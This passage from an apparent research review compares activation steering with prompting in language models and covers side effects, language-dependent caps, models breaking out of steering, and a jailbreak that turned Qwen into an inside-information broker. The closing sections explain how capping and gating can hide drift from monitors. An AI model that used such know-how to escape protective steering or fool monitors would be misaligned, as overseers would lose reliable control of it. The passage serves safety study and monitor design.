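| Multi-turn, prompting | 9.50% | 4.67% | 1.00% |
| Multi-turn, best steering method | 10.50% | 7.00% | 1.17% |

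Prompting was clearly better on follow-ups. On the multi-turn test, the best of five or six steering methods beat prompting by only 6, 14 and 1 conversations out of 600, and the best method differed from model to model. Neither approach made these small models reliable.

Prompting outperformed steering by a much wider margin when the target was exact wording. It produced the required format in 90% to 96% of answers, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method. No steering method made a model end any answer with the sentence "Hope this helps!"

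The steering methods in this benchmark all apply a fixed push, so it doesn't test capping or gating. In its safety test, models only label proposed actions as safe or unsafe. Steering sometimes beat prompting on this test by one or two percentage points, but the experiments on judgment and action showed that labelling actions more accurately doesn't necessarily stop a model from taking unsafe ones.

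### Side effects and calibration

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including a gated one, for making two Gemma models express chosen concepts in their answers. Concept expression and relevance to the question were each scored from 0 to 2. In the smaller model, the gated method raised the concept score by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Across both models, any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. This task is a harder test for a gate than prevention is, because the concept has to appear in every answer and the gate can seldom stay closed.

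Steering along a direction perpendicular to those for other behaviours doesn't reliably leave those behaviours unchanged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which perpendicular steering vectors still interfered with one another.

A cap also protects normal behaviour only in settings where it has been calibrated. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activation when answering as itself lay below the threshold calibrated on English. A cap at that threshold would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, most strongly in the ones with little text on the web. The paper measured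 activations but not capped replies, so the change might be harmless or even make the model safer, but the cap would no longer act only when something goes wrong.

### Switching back

A model sometimes escapes steering while it is still being applied. In one example from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. It successfully restarted like this in 3.8% of its answers, compared with under 1% of those from four smaller models. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

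The off-topic text itself seems to trigger the restart. Given an opening that was already off topic, an unsteered model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. A steered model tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of them, so steering hinders recovery but doesn't rule it out. The same ability might undo protective steering if the model treated the resulting text as a mistake, though these experiments used only irrelevant topics.

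Ordinary conversation can also reverse a switch. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a jailbreak turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. Several practical questions about investing then brought its projection back into the assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

### When an intervention hides the warning

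Capping can hide drift from a monitor that reads the same projection, because the value just after the cap is never below τ, no matter how large the correction. A monitor should therefore read the projection before the first capped layer. The amount the cap adds should also be recorded, because it measures how far the model would have drifted without the cap.

The Qwen example suggests that a reading taken before the capped layers can remain informative. Lu and colleagues tracked the projection at the middle of the network and capped only later layers. Attention at the middle layers can't reach activations from later ones, even at previous tokens, so the cap could affect this reading only through the words the model wrote. With capping, the projection no longer dropped after the jailbreak, which means the conversation itself had changed.

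Gates have a similar weakness to capped readings. Once steering in earlier layers has pushed an activation away from toxic text, gates in later layers respond less strongly. This mattered little for the results of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who found that gates trained with the steering in place did about as well as gates trained without it. But a monitor that used the later gates to measure toxicity would still underestimate how much was present before steering.

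In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of drift in long coding sessions, steering Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis moved its projection steadily back towards the normal range. However, a judge's score for the model's visible behaviour did not recover, and tended to fall as the projection rose (correlation −0.80). The projection alone would therefore have given the false impression that the intervention had worked.

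Large pushes may also upset monitors that read other directions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) derives how visible an added vector is against the ordinary variation between prompts:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. If they vary along *v* with a standard deviation of 2, independently of other directions, a push of 3 gives a ratio of 1.5 and a push of 20 gives 10. An activation ten standard deviations from normal is unlike anything in a probe's training data, so developers need to retest their probes with the intervention switched on.
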